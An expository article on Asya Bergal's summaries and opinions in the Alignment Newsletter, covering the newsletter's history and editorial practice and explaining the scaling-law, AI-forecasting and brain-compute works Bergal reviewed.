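# Asya Bergal's summaries and opinions in the Alignment Newsletter

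## The newsletter and what Asya Bergal wrote for it

The Alignment Newsletter, which was weekly for most of its life, published short summaries of and opinions on new research in AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. Rohin Shah started it in April 2018 as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and continued to run it and write most of it after moving to the AI company DeepMind. Several other people also wrote for it, including Asya Bergal, then a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI and other technologies progress. Bergal signed at least seven items between March 2020 and February 2021, most of them about the pace of AI progress and what drives it.

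*Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2018), an index on the discussion site LessWrong, lists 173 numbered issues, the first from 9 April 2018. The early titles give little more than a number and a date. From the 54th issue on, each title names a main topic and opens with a tag such as "AN #54", which writers in the field also use to cite the issue. Robert Miles recorded an audio edition, the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, which lists AN #173, the last issue in the index, under July 2022. By then the newsletter no longer came out weekly, and Shah had titled the previous issue "Sorry for the long hiatus!"

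The newsletter had a small, specialised readership. According to the EA (effective altruism) Forum's reference entry on the newsletter, it had over 2,400 subscribers in April 2021. A later version of the entry put the figure above 2,600 in May 2022. Shah surveyed readers in 2021 and got 66 responses, with people who worked in the field more likely to respond than the typical subscriber. On a scale from one ("Useless") to five ("This is amazing!"), respondents rated the newsletter as a whole 4.47, its regular summaries 4.27 and its opinions 3.95. The benefit they mentioned most often was keeping up with the field, especially with work that had not appeared on the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers post.

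Shah also kept a public spreadsheet of every summary, so readers could still use the summaries after the week they came out. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah (2019) advised readers who came across an interesting paper to search the spreadsheet for it and read the summary and any opinion before deciding whether to read the paper. Shah expected most of the summaries to be more useful for that decision than the paper's own abstract.

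### How an item was built

An issue opened with its highlights, followed by sections such as technical AI alignment, forecasting, AI strategy and policy, and other progress in AI. Each item began with a work's title and authors, then a tag with the summarizer's first name.

The lead item of Alignment Newsletter #125 shows the full form of an item. It begins with the title, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, the names of Tom Henighan, Jared Kaplan and Mor Katz, and the tag "summarized by Asya". Bergal then lists the findings, spends a paragraph on a puzzle in the results and points to further reading. Under the label "Asya's opinion", Bergal discusses what was surprising and what remained unclear. Under "Rohin's opinion", Shah adds some speculation about general AI to Bergal's points. Few items had all these parts. In the same issue, Bergal's item on DeepSpeed, Microsoft's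 free software for training very large models, has a summary but no opinion.

Shah explained the difference between summaries and opinions in AN #149, a 2021 issue on the newsletter's editorial policy. Shah wrote summaries that a work's authors would agree with, and used opinions for Shah's own beliefs, which the authors might not share. Shah usually left claims that seemed wrong out of a summary, so a paper may contain claims that Shah's summary omits. If such a claim was central to the work, Shah kept it in the summary and typically objected to it in the opinion. Shah often let authors comment on the text before publication, and reported that they were usually happy with it apart from specific nitpicks.

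The policy also covers how Shah selected works. Shah looked for something conceptually new, decent evidence that it was true or useful, and a plausible way it could help an alignment researcher. General progress in machine learning qualified because Shah thought a good picture of how AI develops should be very useful for alignment research. This is why the newsletter could include a software release like DeepSpeed. The narrower test for a highlight was whether most technical alignment researchers would find the work useful to read.

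All of this describes Shah's own practice as of 2021, and Shah said expressly that it was not a commitment. How closely Bergal followed it can only be inferred. Bergal's summaries mostly report the work, including limitations that authors admitted, but they sometimes include small comments of Bergal's own. The summary in AN #125 introduces one finding with "Interestingly", and the one in AN #136 recommends a graph. Bergal's judgments of a work's importance, and doubts about what it implies, are almost all in the opinions.

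### From volunteers to a team

For its first year and a half, the newsletter depended on Shah and a handful of volunteers. On 21 August 2019, Shah advertised for people to write summaries and opinions, possibly for pay (Shah 2019, *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*). Applicants had to send an example of each by 6 September. Shah wanted people who were likely to write at least 20 summaries in total, and called the arrangement experimental, with about an 80% chance of becoming long-term.

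A month later, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley research centre where Shah was a student, announced the result in *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). The newsletter now had eight active summarizers and a formal application process, and everyone who helped could choose to be paid. Georg Arndt took over from Shah as publisher. CHAI also reported that the team had standardized its processes and norms, which is some reason to think that Shah's later account of summaries and opinions holds roughly for the other contributors too.

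Once several people were writing for the newsletter, it mattered whose name was on an item. Shah told readers of a bonus issue on *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that it lacked the usual "summarized by" tags because Shah had written all of it.

According to Coefficient Giving's staff profile *Asya Bergal*, Bergal has a degree in computer science and engineering from MIT and worked as a trader and software engineer at a cryptocurrency hedge fund, and as a researcher at AI Impacts, before joining the organisation in April 2021. The organisation, a grant-maker, was then called Open Philanthropy. Bergal is now an associate program officer there, on a team that builds up the field of work on global catastrophic risks.

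### The items Bergal signed

Bergal's tag is on two items in Alignment Newsletter (AN) #90, three in AN #125, and one each in AN #136 and AN #137. In AN #90, Wentworth's essay *Demons in Imperfect Search* describes a way that search processes can go wrong, and *Tessellating Hills*, by a forum user called DaemonicSigil, is an attempt to reproduce that problem in a small simulation. The three items in AN #125 are on the Henighan paper, DeepSpeed, and an anonymous paper about how quickly AI systems have come to learn from less experience. The two items from 2021 are on Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a forum post that projects the abilities of future language models, and *Scaling Laws for Transfer* by Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), a paper about the value of general training for a specific task.

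| Issue | Date | Work and authors | Subject | Opinion by Bergal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AN #90 | 11 March 2020 | *Demons in Imperfect Search*, John Wentworth | Self-reinforcing failures in search processes | Yes |
| AN #90 | 11 March 2020 | *Tessellating Hills*, DaemonicSigil | A toy model of such a failure | Yes |
| AN #125 | Late 2020 | *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan and colleagues | How models of images, video and mathematics improve with size | Yes, and a second by Shah |
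| AN #125 | Late 2020 | *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, anonymous | How fast the need for training experience has fallen | Yes |
| AN #125 | Late 2020 | *DeepSpeed*, the DeepSpeed team at Microsoft | Software for training very large models | No |
| AN #136 | Early 2021 | *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden | What larger language models might be able to do | Yes |
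| AN #137 | February 2021 | *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez and colleagues | How much task data general training can replace | Yes, and a second by Shah |

Bergal may have written more than these seven for the newsletter. The list should be complete from AN #125 to AN #137, because in AN #136 Bergal referred to AN #125 as "my last summary". The earliest of the seven appeared in March 2020 and the latest in February 2021, two months before Bergal moved to grant-making.

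Four of the seven items relate to forecasting in the broad sense that a reader could use them to estimate how capable AI will be at a given time or level of spending. Of these four, only the anonymous paper on training experience clearly appears under the newsletter's "Forecasting" heading; the Henighan and Hernandez papers went into the highlights. Of the other three items, two concern a possible alignment failure and one is the software release.

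These items were prominent, as each of the four issues takes its title from a work that Bergal summarized. AN #136, for example, is titled "How well will GPT-N perform on downstream tasks?" The issues drew little discussion on LessWrong, where Shah's index lists between zero and seven comments for each. One reader of AN #125 did praise Bergal's summaries and opinions on "the two scaling papers", and the comparison between them, as especially enjoyable.

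Other contributors also covered forecasting. Shah wrote the long account of Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines in Alignment Newsletter #121. A contributor who signed as Nicholas covered David Roodman's model of the long-run human trajectory in #105 and AI Impacts' study of sudden jumps in technology in #90. Because Nicholas covered the AI Impacts study, Bergal did not have to review an employer's work, whether or not anyone had planned it that way.

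### Bergal as a subject of the newsletter

Bergal also appears in the newsletter as an author of research it reviews. The main example is AN #80, "Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists" (longtermists are people who give great moral weight to the far future). It covers interviews that AI Impacts held with people who were fairly optimistic about AI risk, including a conversation with Shah that is credited to Shah, Bergal, Robert Long and Sara Haxhia.

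Shah also wrote the summary of that conversation, so the views in it are Shah's own. Shah expected researchers to see problems coming and solve them, since nobody wants to build a misaligned AI, and expected the machine-learning community to find real solutions where others expected patches that fail on stronger systems. Bergal helped draw out these views, but nothing in the item is Bergal's opinion, so it does not belong in the table. It got far more response than anything in the table, with 95 comments on LessWrong, the most of any issue.

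AI Safety Papers, a web app for browsing a database of safety research, reproduced the newsletter's summaries under the label "Shah blurb". Shah asked for the label to be changed to "Alignment Newsletter blurb", because other people had written some of the summaries, and the developer replied that this would be easy to do. Shah also asked for each blurb to link to the issue it came from, so that people could find the opinions. Someone who read Bergal's summaries only in the app would not have learned what Bergal thought of the papers.

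### Some terms from machine learning

Most of the works in the table are about neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.

*Loss* measures how badly a model predicts its data, so lower is better. Language models usually use cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). A loss of zero would require giving every right token a probability of one, which no model can do on real text because people do not write predictably enough.

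*Compute* is the total calculation used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

*Pretraining* is a first round of training on a large general dataset, and *fine-tuning* is a later round on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Hernandez and colleagues, for example, pretrained models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and compared them with models trained only on Python.

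OpenAI presented the language model GPT-3 in 2020. In the paper that introduced it, Tom Brown and colleagues tested eight models of different sizes on a range of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* is based on these scores. In it, Finnveden points out that the benchmark tasks differ from the task the models trained on, which was predicting the next token. A formula for how loss falls as models grow therefore does not, on its own, give a larger model's benchmark score.

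## Summaries of papers on scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that describes how a model's loss falls as its size, training data or compute grows. Developers can use it to estimate how good a large model will be before paying to train it, and to decide how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published influential scaling laws for language models in early 2020. The two scaling-law papers that Bergal covered extend this work beyond plain text. Henighan and colleagues asked whether models of other kinds of data follow the same pattern, and Hernandez and colleagues asked how much training on one kind of data helps with another.

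### Images, video and mathematics

Henighan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, on several kinds of data. Some models predicted the pixels of images or parts of encoded images, and others predicted frames of encoded video. Some predicted captions from images or images from captions. The rest answered automatically generated math questions on topics such as arithmetic, calculus and probability.

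In every case the loss L followed a formula of the same form:

L(C) = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α

C is the compute used in training, and L∞, C₀ and α are constants fitted to the results. The second term is a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute shrinks it by the same proportion. If α were 0.1, ten times the compute would leave 79% of it. This term is the *reducible loss*, an estimate of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. L∞ is the *irreducible loss*, an estimate of the randomness in the data, which even a perfect model could not predict.

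In Alignment Newsletter #125, Bergal explains this interpretation but leaves out a vivid example from the paper. Henighan and colleagues found that billion-parameter models had almost no reducible loss left on photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels.

Bergal gave more space to an experiment in which Henighan and colleagues took models trained to generate images and fine-tuned them to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Larger models classified better, again following a power law, whereas models trained on ImageNet from scratch got worse beyond a certain size. The fine-tuned models also kept improving at sizes where the generative loss had begun to level off. Henighan and colleagues concluded that making a model larger may still improve it considerably even when it is close to its irreducible loss.

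Other results were less favourable to larger models. A model with one billion parameters used about 10% of the information in a caption when predicting the image, and reaching 20% would take three trillion parameters. In mathematics, larger models did better on problems harder than those in training, but only to the extent that they also did better on the training problems.

The most practically important finding was that the best model size for a given amount of compute, C, grew as roughly C^0.7 for every kind of data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so the amount of data should grow as roughly C^0.3. A developer with ten times the compute would therefore make the model about five times as large and train it on about twice as much data. Bergal's summary advises putting most of the extra compute into bigger models.

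Bergal's item on DeepSpeed, in the same issue, covers the engineering that such models required. Microsoft had found a way to split training across machines so that 800 of Nvidia's V100 chips could in theory train a model of over a trillion parameters. Another feature used CPU memory to let a single V100 handle a model of 13 billion parameters. Microsoft had also compressed the messages that machines exchange during training, cutting communication by up to a factor of five.

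Bergal also described a contradiction in the scaling laws. One law predicts the loss for a given amount of compute, used optimally. Another predicts the lowest loss possible with a given amount of data. The compute law is steeper, and following it means adding data only slowly as compute grows. With enough compute, it predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for the data used, so at least one of the laws must fail by then.

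Henighan and colleagues offered a possible explanation. As models grow, they extract more information from each piece of data, which makes the compute curve steep. Once they extract nearly all of that information, the curve should flatten, and extra compute should go mostly into more data. Bergal added that if this is right, overfitting may set the eventual limit. A model overfits when it learns patterns in its training data that do not hold elsewhere.

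### Bergal's doubt and Shah's bet

Bergal was "really excited" to see more experiments of this kind. The results suggested to Bergal that smooth, predictable scaling is likely a feature of most generative models, not just models of text. The shared exponent of about 0.7 surprised Bergal, who suspected a deeper cause and mentioned a theory paper, as yet unread, that might explain it. The ImageNet result somewhat supported the view that AI systems will do much of their learning from unlabeled data.

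But Bergal thought the most important questions were about how loss translates into performance on tasks that people care about. Bergal felt "very unsure" that fine-tuned generative models, trained on the data then available, would have transformative abilities even with 100,000 times more compute.

Shah was more willing to draw conclusions about general AI. He was struck by how well the laws fitted, even for mathematics, which seems to require reasoning. Shah took this as a sign that ability at such tasks will rise smoothly, and that "reasoning" is just a name for a certain level of ability. He objected to a stricter definition, under which a network reasons only if it runs a procedure known to give the right answer every time, because by that standard humans do not reason either. Shah conceded that the models had not yet reached the level people would call reasoning, so a sudden jump was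 still possible, but he did not expect one.

The two opinions are compatible, since Shah was writing about the shape of progress and Bergal about how far it would go. But Shah inferred smooth gains in ability from smooth improvement in loss, and Bergal considered the link between loss and ability unsettled. Later experiments support Bergal's caution. *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task* (2024) covers language models pretrained and then fine-tuned for machine translation. When the pretraining data suited the task well, adding more of it improved both the loss and translation quality. With a moderate mismatch, the loss sometimes kept improving while the translations got worse or fluctuated.

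Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review* lists two more relevant results from 2022. Tay and colleagues greatly improved models' performance on downstream tasks with a small amount of extra pretraining on a different objective, so performance can change a lot with little extra compute. Caballero and colleagues found that it is hard to predict from small-scale experiments where a scaling curve will break from its trend. Their finding weakens any argument, including Shah's, that progress will be smooth because the trend has fit well so far, but it does not show that a jump is likely.

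### When data is scarce

In the same issue, Bergal summarized an anonymous paper on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. Data is hard to collect in this field, whereas the models in the Henighan paper had almost as much as they could use. The anonymous paper measured how many samples of experience successive methods needed to reach a fixed score on Atari video games and on simulated control tasks, such as moving a virtual body.

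Sample efficiency had grown exponentially, with an estimated doubling time of 10 to 18 months on Atari. On control tasks, the estimate was 5 to 24 months when the system received exact measurements such as positions and speeds, and 4 to 9 months when it received only images. These ranges are wide enough that the Atari estimates imply anywhere from about a tenfold to a 64-fold gain over five years.

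Most of the gains came from better algorithms rather than larger models. These included algorithms that reuse experience gathered under earlier strategies and algorithms that learn a model of their environment. Bergal's summary also includes the paper's caveats that its data came from published training curves for only three tasks, and that its analysis could not show how much of the progress came from more careful tuning of settings.

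Bergal was surprised by the speed of progress and praised the paper's thorough list of limitations, but was unsure how gains on a few fixed tasks relate to progress in control more broadly. Bergal also compared the paper with Henighan's. In robotics, where real-world data is scarce, progress still depended on algorithms that learn from fewer samples or carry over better from simulations. Bergal suggested that AI systems from data-rich fields might eventually develop such algorithms faster than people could.

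Pretraining is another way to deal with a shortage of data, and Hernandez and colleagues tried to measure how much it helps. Bergal's summary of their paper led AN #137, which Shah titled "Quantifying the benefits of pretraining on downstream task performance". The paper measures performance as loss on Python code, so Bergal's question about useful tasks remains open, but the results do show how far plentiful data of one kind can substitute for scarce data of another.

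Besides the models pretrained on English text and those trained only on Python, Hernandez and colleagues trained a third group that started with a mixture of text and code in other programming languages. To compare the groups, each with models of many sizes, they defined the *effective data transferred* as the amount of extra Python that a model of the same size, starting from scratch, would need to match the pretrained model's loss. If a pretrained model reaches a certain loss after 2 million characters of Python, and one trained from scratch needs 50 million, the effective data transferred is 48 million characters.

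For models pretrained on text, the fitted formula is:

D_T = 19,000 × (D_F)^0.18 × N^0.38

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the Python used in fine-tuning, both in characters, and N is the number of parameters. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 140 million characters, or about 475 times D_F. Hernandez and colleagues read a multiple of about 1,000 from their plotted results for the same case, so the formula can be off by a factor of two for a single model.

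Given these exponents, doubling the fine-tuning data raises D_T by only 13%, so pretraining multiplies a small dataset by a much larger factor than a large one. Making the model ten times larger raises D_T about as much as using 100 times more Python. Pretraining on the mixture of text and code gives a different constant (210,000) and a lower exponent for data (0.096), but the same exponent for model size. In the example above, the mixture would transfer nearly four times as much as text alone.

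The formula holds only when fine-tuning data is scarce. With plenty of Python data, a small pretrained model can perform worse than one trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues called this *ossification*, meaning that pretraining leaves the model's parameters poorly able to adapt to the new data. The measure also leaves out the compute used for pretraining, which is reasonable for someone who downloads a finished model but not for the company training it.

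Hernandez and colleagues tested transfer only to Python, so their constants may not hold for other tasks. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) covers more datasets and uses a scaling law with a "transfer gap" term, which measures how much pretraining on one kind of data leaves unlearned about another. Pretraining is a cost-effective way to improve performance when the gap is small, but collecting good fine-tuning data is more cost-effective when the gap is large. The gap varied considerably between datasets, so a developer would have to measure it for each new task.

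### The Chinchilla correction

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned the advice to put most extra compute into bigger models, in a paper that Shah summarized in AN #173. Hoffmann's team, too, assumed that as compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^a and the best amount of data as C^b. Since compute is proportional to model size times the amount of data, a and b must add up to one.

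Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *a* in three ways. In the one Shah liked best, they trained models of different sizes with the same compute budget, giving the smaller models more data. They fitted a parabola to the losses, and its lowest point marked the best model size for that budget. They repeated this for other budgets to see how the best size grows with compute, which gave an *a* of 0.49. The other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.46.

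| Source of the estimate | Exponent for model size | With 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 (text) | 0.74 | Model 5.5 times larger, 1.8 times the data |
| Henighan and colleagues, 2020 (images, video, mathematics) | About 0.7 | Model 5 times larger, 2 times the data |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 (text) | About 0.5 | Model 3.2 times larger, 3.2 times the data |

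DeepMind tested the new law by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, its earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of measures. It also needed less compute to run. Shah describes the existing models as "significantly overtrained", which is misleading because researchers usually call models undertrained when they are too large for the amount of data they learned from, as these were.

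Epoch AI attributes the difference from Kaplan's result to better choices of hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training, and to tests at larger scale. Bergal summarized the Henighan paper accurately, but the paper's advice on model size is therefore out of date, at least for text. Hoffmann and colleagues did not retest images or video. But Kaplan worked on both 2020 papers, so the exponent that surprised Bergal may partly reflect methods the two teams shared.

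Bergal's paragraph on the contradiction has held up better. Bergal wrote that the compute law could not continue indefinitely and that data would eventually matter more. Henighan and colleagues had expected a change at some larger scale, but Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should already have been adding data as fast as parameters.

### Why different data might give similar laws

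About four months after Bergal wondered about a deeper cause, Alignment Newsletter #140 included Shah's summary of a theory of scaling laws by Yasaman Bahri, Ethan Dyer, Jared Kaplan and others. The theory assumes that data such as images, though described by many numbers, varies in a much smaller number of ways, d. Training examples are then like points scattered through a d-dimensional space, and halving the distance between neighbours takes about 2^d times as many points. With D examples, the distance shrinks as D^(−1/d).

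A network that draws straight lines between the examples makes errors proportional to the square of the distance between them. If the loss is the square of the error, it falls as D^(−4/d). A similar argument applies when model size is the limit. In most of the paper's tests, the measured exponent was close to 4/d. For GPT language models it was clearly larger, which the theory allows, since 4/d is only a minimum.

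The theory also suggests why the best way to divide compute between model size and data might be the same for different kinds of data. If loss falls at the same rate with parameters as with data, the best model size grows as C^0.5 whatever the value of d, so images and text would call for the same split even if one is much harder to learn. The exponent of 0.5 matches the Chinchilla estimate. An exponent of 0.7 would require loss to fall more than twice as steeply with data as with parameters.

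Researchers still disagree about where the exponents in scaling laws come from. Millidge (2025), in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars, Not Ourselves*, traces them to the data. Natural images and text both contain a few strong patterns and many weaker ones, whose strength falls off as a power law, and networks learn the strong ones first. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents come from general features of transformers and their training, and stay the same across a wide range of data. Training the same network on artificial data with a different distribution of strong and weak patterns could help decide between these views. The exponent should change if Millidge is right, but often stay the same if Liu and Gore are.

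Under both accounts, developers can still improve the coefficients, the constants that multiply the power law. For example, if loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.1, cutting the coefficient by 10% lowers loss as much as nearly tripling the compute.

### How developers use the laws now

Developers still use scaling laws to plan large models, but a law fitted to one design may not suit another. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, found that several newer kinds of model often depart from the traditional laws. These include multimodal models, models that look up documents as they work, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The finding on multimodal models counts against reading the Henighan paper as evidence for one law that covers everything.

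Even for an ordinary language model, the Chinchilla split only minimizes loss for a fixed amount of training compute. A company that expects heavy use also has to pay to run the model, so it can save money overall by training a smaller model on more data than the split recommends.

Smooth scaling also depends on the quality of the training run. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), it appeared only after researchers had removed a series of bottlenecks. The last of these is infrastructure: large-scale data, ways to divide the work among machines, good hyperparameters, and tools for catching numerical errors and instability. Now that most of the other research is done, infrastructure is often the hardest part in practice. The DeepSpeed release is an example of this kind of work.

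## Summaries on when AI might match human ability

Developers can use scaling laws to predict a larger model's loss, but not which jobs the model could do. Bergal raised this problem in the opinion on the Henighan paper, and later summarized a forum post about it, Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, in Alignment Newsletter #136. Bergal had also summarized an estimate of the human brain's computing power in Alignment Newsletter #118, from autumn 2020. Both works are relevant to how large and expensive a model with human-like abilities might have to be. Neither gives a date for such a model, and Bergal did not add one.

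### From test scores to training costs

Finnveden started from the benchmark scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper and, to compare different benchmarks, put them on a common scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% is the best possible result. On a test with four options per question, for example, guessing gives 25%, so a model that answers 70% correctly is 60% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

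Finnveden then plotted these scores against each model's loss. As loss fell, scores on most benchmarks rose smoothly and at a similar rate. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words, and ANLI, a set of questions designed to defeat transformer language models. Scores on these hardly rose until loss reached its lowest levels. Finnveden fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves to the results, and preferred the S-curves because progress will probably slow as scores approach the maximum.

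Kaplan's scaling laws relate loss to model size, data and compute, so Finnveden could estimate how much compute a given score would need and multiply that by the price of compute. Near-best scores seemed to need at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost about $1 billion at the time. Finnveden thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to one million times GPT-3's compute would be enough. That would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at the time, but only $1 billion to $10 billion after another five to ten years of hardware and software improvements.

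GPT-3 scored about as well as the smaller models' results suggested it would. It improved sharply at arithmetic and unscrambling, but Finnveden thought this was because those tasks are narrow and become easy once a model learns the one trick each requires. Finnveden therefore thought it less likely than before that a little more scaling would suddenly lead to much better performance on a wide range of tasks.

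The scores are harder to interpret than to extrapolate. Finnveden would not be impressed by human-level performance on a single benchmark, because a model may achieve it very differently from how a person would. Human-level scores on almost all the benchmarks, with only a few examples of each task, might be impressive. Finnveden guessed that such a model could automate a lot of customer service, personal and research assistance, and routine programming. This would probably not be transformative, but Finnveden advised preparing in case it was.

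### Bergal on benchmarks and jobs

Bergal called Finnveden's post excellent, expected to refer to it many times, and agreed with its list of tasks, but wanted more work on which sets of benchmark scores would be enough to automate particular jobs. Many jobs need a mix of skills and reasoning, and commenters on the post had debated whether existing benchmarks captured much of that mix. Bergal found it plausible that automation would be "discontinuous", with much of it possible only once a system was fairly general.

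This is compatible with Finnveden's smooth curves. Suppose a job has ten steps that all have to go right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the job 35% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it 90% of the time. A modest gain on a benchmark could then turn a model that needs constant checking into one that an employer can rely on.

Recent evidence supports Bergal's doubt about inferring job performance from benchmarks. In a report dated 17 November 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Kelly Hong tested six models on tasks from the research group's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that scored highest on its combined benchmark index.

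### The computing power of a brain

The item in AN #118 covers a blog post by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Bergal joined the following year. The post summarizes his much longer report, which uses four methods to estimate how many FLOP per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to perform any cognitive task that the human brain can. This is the compute needed to run a system, and training one takes far more in total.

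| Method | Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons, and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Retina, from Hans Moravec's figures | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Retina, from recent neural networks | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Visual cortex, from an image classifier | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | The brain's energy use | At most 7 × 10^21 |
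| Communication | Comparison with a V100 chip | 10^14 |
| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The *mechanistic* method is to estimate what it would take to model the brain's low-level workings closely enough to reproduce human abilities. Carlsmith included the electrical signalling between neurons and the processes behind learning, and argued that the brain's other kinds of signalling would not add much. Some considerations weakly suggested a smaller figure.

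With the *functional* method, Carlsmith took a part of the brain whose job a computer can roughly do and scaled up to the whole brain. Estimates based on the retina vary widely, because newer neural networks that predict how retinal cells fire need far more computing power than the robotics researcher Hans Moravec had estimated for the retina. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith assumed that 0.3% to 10% of its work is classifying images, and that an existing image classifier would need 10 to 1,000 times more computing power to match people. Carlsmith called the percentage range somewhat arbitrary and put very little weight on the results, but thought they weakly suggested that the mechanistic range was not radically too low.

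The *limit* method uses physics to put a ceiling on the FLOP/s a computer would need to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain uses about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. This is a ceiling on FLOP/s only if the brain erases at least one bit for each operation the computer would need, which Carlsmith and various experts thought very likely.

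The *communication* method compares how quickly information moves in brains and in computers. Carlsmith thought the method had a number of problems and called the figures extremely preliminary.

Overall, Carlsmith thought that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance that a system would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s. A V100, the Nvidia chip that Microsoft used in the DeepSpeed work, could do up to 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them could in theory reach 10^15. Carlsmith warned that the software might be very hard to create, and that FLOP/s is not the only thing that matters when comparing computing systems.

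Bergal "really liked" the post, found its reasoning "extremely legible and transparent", and didn't disagree with any of its estimates or conclusions. But Bergal had not finished the full report, so was approving the argument in outline, without having checked the neuroscience behind it. Shah added no opinion to this item or the one on Finnveden.

### Two estimates that agree

In Alignment Newsletter #121, Shah covered the most influential use of Carlsmith's work, a draft report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. The report forecasts transformative AI, defined as AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Drawing heavily on Carlsmith, Cotra took 10^15 FLOP/s as the median for the brain, and raised it to 10^16 because algorithms in 2020 were probably less efficient than brains. Cotra then assumed that the model would run 0.1 to 10 times per second, using 1 to 100 operations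 per parameter each time. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 parameters, with a median of 3 × 10^14.

Training such a model would take about 10^13 data points. Each data point lasts for the model's *horizon*, the time it must act before it gets useful feedback. Cotra considered horizons from one second to 32 years, and called the horizon the most uncertain part of the estimate. Cotra also considered other anchors, such as the total computation of all animal brains during evolution, and then compared the compute needed with what developers could afford each year. Cotra's median estimate for when someone would be able and willing to train a transformative model was 2052.

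Finnveden estimated that a model would need about 10^15 parameters to match human scores on the GPT-3 benchmarks, which is close to Cotra's median. Bergal thought this "quite noteworthy", since Finnveden's number was based on test scores and Cotra's on the brain, and took it as some evidence that both were in the right range for human-like abilities.

It was reasonable to give this agreement some weight, but probably not much, because Cotra's range covers a factor of 10,000 and many other answers would also have seemed to agree. Finnveden also relied on Kaplan's scaling laws, which put too much extra compute into model size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. With 300,000 times the compute, Kaplan's exponent gives a model with about 2 × 10^15 parameters, while the later Chinchilla exponent of 0.5 gives about 10^14. The corrected figure is still within Cotra's range but about 20 times smaller.

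### Reasons to expect a long wait

Before writing either item, Bergal had given a 20-minute talk, *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, which Shah summarized in AN #105. It covered expert surveys, trends in compute, and arguments that current methods are not enough. The question mattered in practice because, if researchers were convinced that the chance of human-level AI within 20 years was below 5%, they might put more effort into building up the field and working on basic theory, and less into experiments.

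Experts' direct answers to surveys usually imply a chance well above 5%, but they depend a lot on how the question is framed. Another approach is to ask experts how much of the way to human-level AI their field has come during their careers, and extrapolate. If an expert thinks the field has come 10% of the way in 20 years, the rest would take another 180 years at the same pace. Bergal had tried this at AI Impacts, and Shah reported the results in Alignment Newsletter #97. Extrapolating from a 2016 survey gave 2056, while an informal survey of about 15 experts by the economist Robin Hanson gave 2392. Hanson had only asked people with at least 20 years in their field. The same restriction moved the 2016 survey's result to 2162, about a century later, so the method is not much help in choosing a date.

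The second argument was that AI progress might slow when growth in spending on compute did. Spending on compute for the largest AI projects had been rising so fast that, on trend, it would reach $200 billion in 2022. A large government could afford that, but the growth would presumably have to slow at that point. Cheaper hardware could make up the difference, but hardware prices had been falling much more slowly than spending had been rising. In separate work with Daniel Kokotajlo, also described in AN #97, Bergal found that processor performance per dollar had grown by only about 16% a year since 2006, which means a tenfold gain takes around 16 years. Computer memory prices had fallen tenfold about every five years since 1957, but the pace since 2010 had been closer to tenfold every 14 years.

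Some researchers also argued that deep learning could never be enough, for instance because it cannot reason about causes or use the knowledge people bring to a task. Bergal set out these arguments without trying to evaluate them, and so drew no specific conclusion. Despite its title, the talk surveys possible reasons for long timelines rather than arguing that timelines are long.

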